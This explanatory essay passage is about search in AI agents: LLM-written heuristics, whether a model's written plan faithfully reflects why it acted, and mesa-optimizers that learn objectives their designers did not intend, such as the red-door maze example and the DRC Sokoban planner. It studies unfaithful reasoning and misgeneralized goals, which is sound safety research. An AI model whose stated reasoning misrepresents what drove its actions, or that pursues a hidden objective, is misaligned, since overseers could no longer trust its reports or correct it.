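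Readable code does not explain why a rule works. When Li and colleagues removed the components of BIFV-MCTS one at a time, every removal lowered performance in the games with trained networks, but the effects in other games were mixed. The researchers suggest that the components work together. The evolved rules also have no convergence proof, although mathematicians can at least analyse an explicit formula. The rules use only named quantities such as visit counts, priors and average values, so unlike MCTSnet's vectors, they can't store other information about a position.

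Language models can also write the evaluation as code, so an observer can trace each score to the lines that produced it, which is hard to do with a value network. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), a model writes a Python function that estimates how far a position is from the goal. An unchanged greedy best-first search, which always expands the position with the lowest estimate, then uses this function. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) applies the idea to planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. On problems solved with both heuristics, the search needed fewer expansions with the generated functions than with a standard hand-written heuristic, with median ratios from 0.02 to 0.92 across seven kinds of problem.

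Such heuristics need not be weaker than small networks. In experiments by Li and colleagues, search with written heuristics beat search with compact trained networks in nearly all direct matches. But specialised game engines were much stronger than both. The evolved programs scored at most 10% in 9 × 9 Go and 7% in chess, even against the engines' entry-level settings.

### Reasoning written as text

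A language-model agent can write its plan in ordinary sentences, but the plan may not show how the agent chose its action. The computer runs the C++ functions, so they are the search rules. A written plan is an output of the network, and the next action may depend on that plan, on internal computation that the text leaves out, or on both. In the Sokoban example, an agent might write that it won't push the box because the passage would be blocked, when it actually avoids the push because similar moves were rare in its training data.

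Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the text is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what determined the action. Researchers can change a step in the plan and check whether the action changes accordingly, much as they edited the DRC's memory. They can also delete the plan or replace it with irrelevant text of the same length, which resembles the sham simulator used with MCTSnet. If the action stays the same after every such change, it probably did not depend on the written plan. A plan that passes these tests does affect the action, but it may still leave out other influences.

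### Does hand-coded search prevent a hidden one?

Transparency matters for safety partly because a network may learn to search for something its designers did not intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops this concern and introduces the term mesa-optimizer, which Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later applied to the DRC. Such a system's objective can differ from the one used to train it, such as a reward, when the two can't be told apart on the training data. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, an agent that looks for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

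Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour internal search when tasks vary widely. In their simplified model, training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the range of possible policies. A learned search that contributes x bits to every task costs f(x) bits to build. Training divides the rest among N different tasks, so each task receives a total of

(P − f(x)) / N + x

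For example, suppose each bit of search takes 20 bits to build. With N tasks, each task loses 20/N bits of tuning and gains 1 bit of search. Search is therefore a net loss with 10 tasks and a net gain with more than 20.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that including a hand-coded search, such as MCTS, might make mesa-optimizers less useful because it already does some of the work that an internal search would do. A hand-coded search might also let designers train the objective directly, for instance by training a model to predict rewards and giving that model to the search. But they caution that the predictions could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training, so this approach alone does not guarantee the right objective.

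Others have questioned whether training favours internal search. In the online discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the work published as a separate post, one reader argued that a large enough network could play chess well using only learned rules of thumb, and pointed out that AlphaZero's network is already good without MCTS. A co-author replied that without MCTS the network is no longer superhuman, and that it may itself be doing some search. Another post, *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, argues that training may instead select simpler mechanisms that pursue a goal without search, as a thermostat does. It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes.

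Sokoban with newly generated levels is close to this exception, and the DRC learned to construct routes and choose between them. It also has a recurrent structure and a memory that persists between moves, both of which Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour internal search. The DRC is therefore evidence that search can develop in a network even when its designers don't build it in.

It does not show that supplying a search would have prevented this. TreeQN gives some reason to doubt that it would, since its network seems to have used parts of the built-in tree for other computation. A direct test would be to train the same recurrent network alone and inside a hand-coded search, then look for internal plans in both. The MuZero agent that used a DRC as its model would be a good starting point.

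### Learning how to search and what to search for

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger argued that when a model searches a large space and selects results by some criterion, that criterion becomes an objective. A system can therefore learn both how to search and what to search for. The selection and backup rules evolved by Li and colleagues determine only how a program explores a game, while the game's payoffs define success.

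VINs, value prediction networks, TreeQN and MuZero have fixed search rules, but they learn what to search for, since their predicted rewards and values determine which future ranks best. A co-author of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* wrote in the discussion that systems with hard-coded optimization are not mesa-optimizers. But such a system can still search competently for the wrong thing. If a VIN had learned to seek red objects, its designers could give it a map with a blue door and a red object, plot the reward map and see the mistake before the agent moved, but only if they thought to test such a map.

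Hubinger and colleagues see a safety advantage in training a model directly to predict reward, because training then favours accurate predictions even where inaccurate ones would lead to better behaviour. Value prediction networks and MuZero come close to this, since their training compares predicted rewards with observed ones. TreeQN's training does so too, but it can also change a predicted reward simply to improve the final estimate. A VIN that learns from a teacher's moves has no reward targets. End-to-end training therefore gives up part of the safety advantage that a hand-coded search could offer.

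MCTSnet learns how to search, and it could also learn its own criterion for a good result. The simulator supplies the true rewards, but the backup network does not have to use them, and MCTSnet is trained to predict its teacher's moves. If it had learned to prefer positions that merely resemble those its teacher usually reached, no reward map or average value would show this. The DRC has no built-in search or separate reward prediction, so it could learn both the procedure and the criterion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues had to work out how the network plans before they could discover that its criterion leaves out the penalty for each step.
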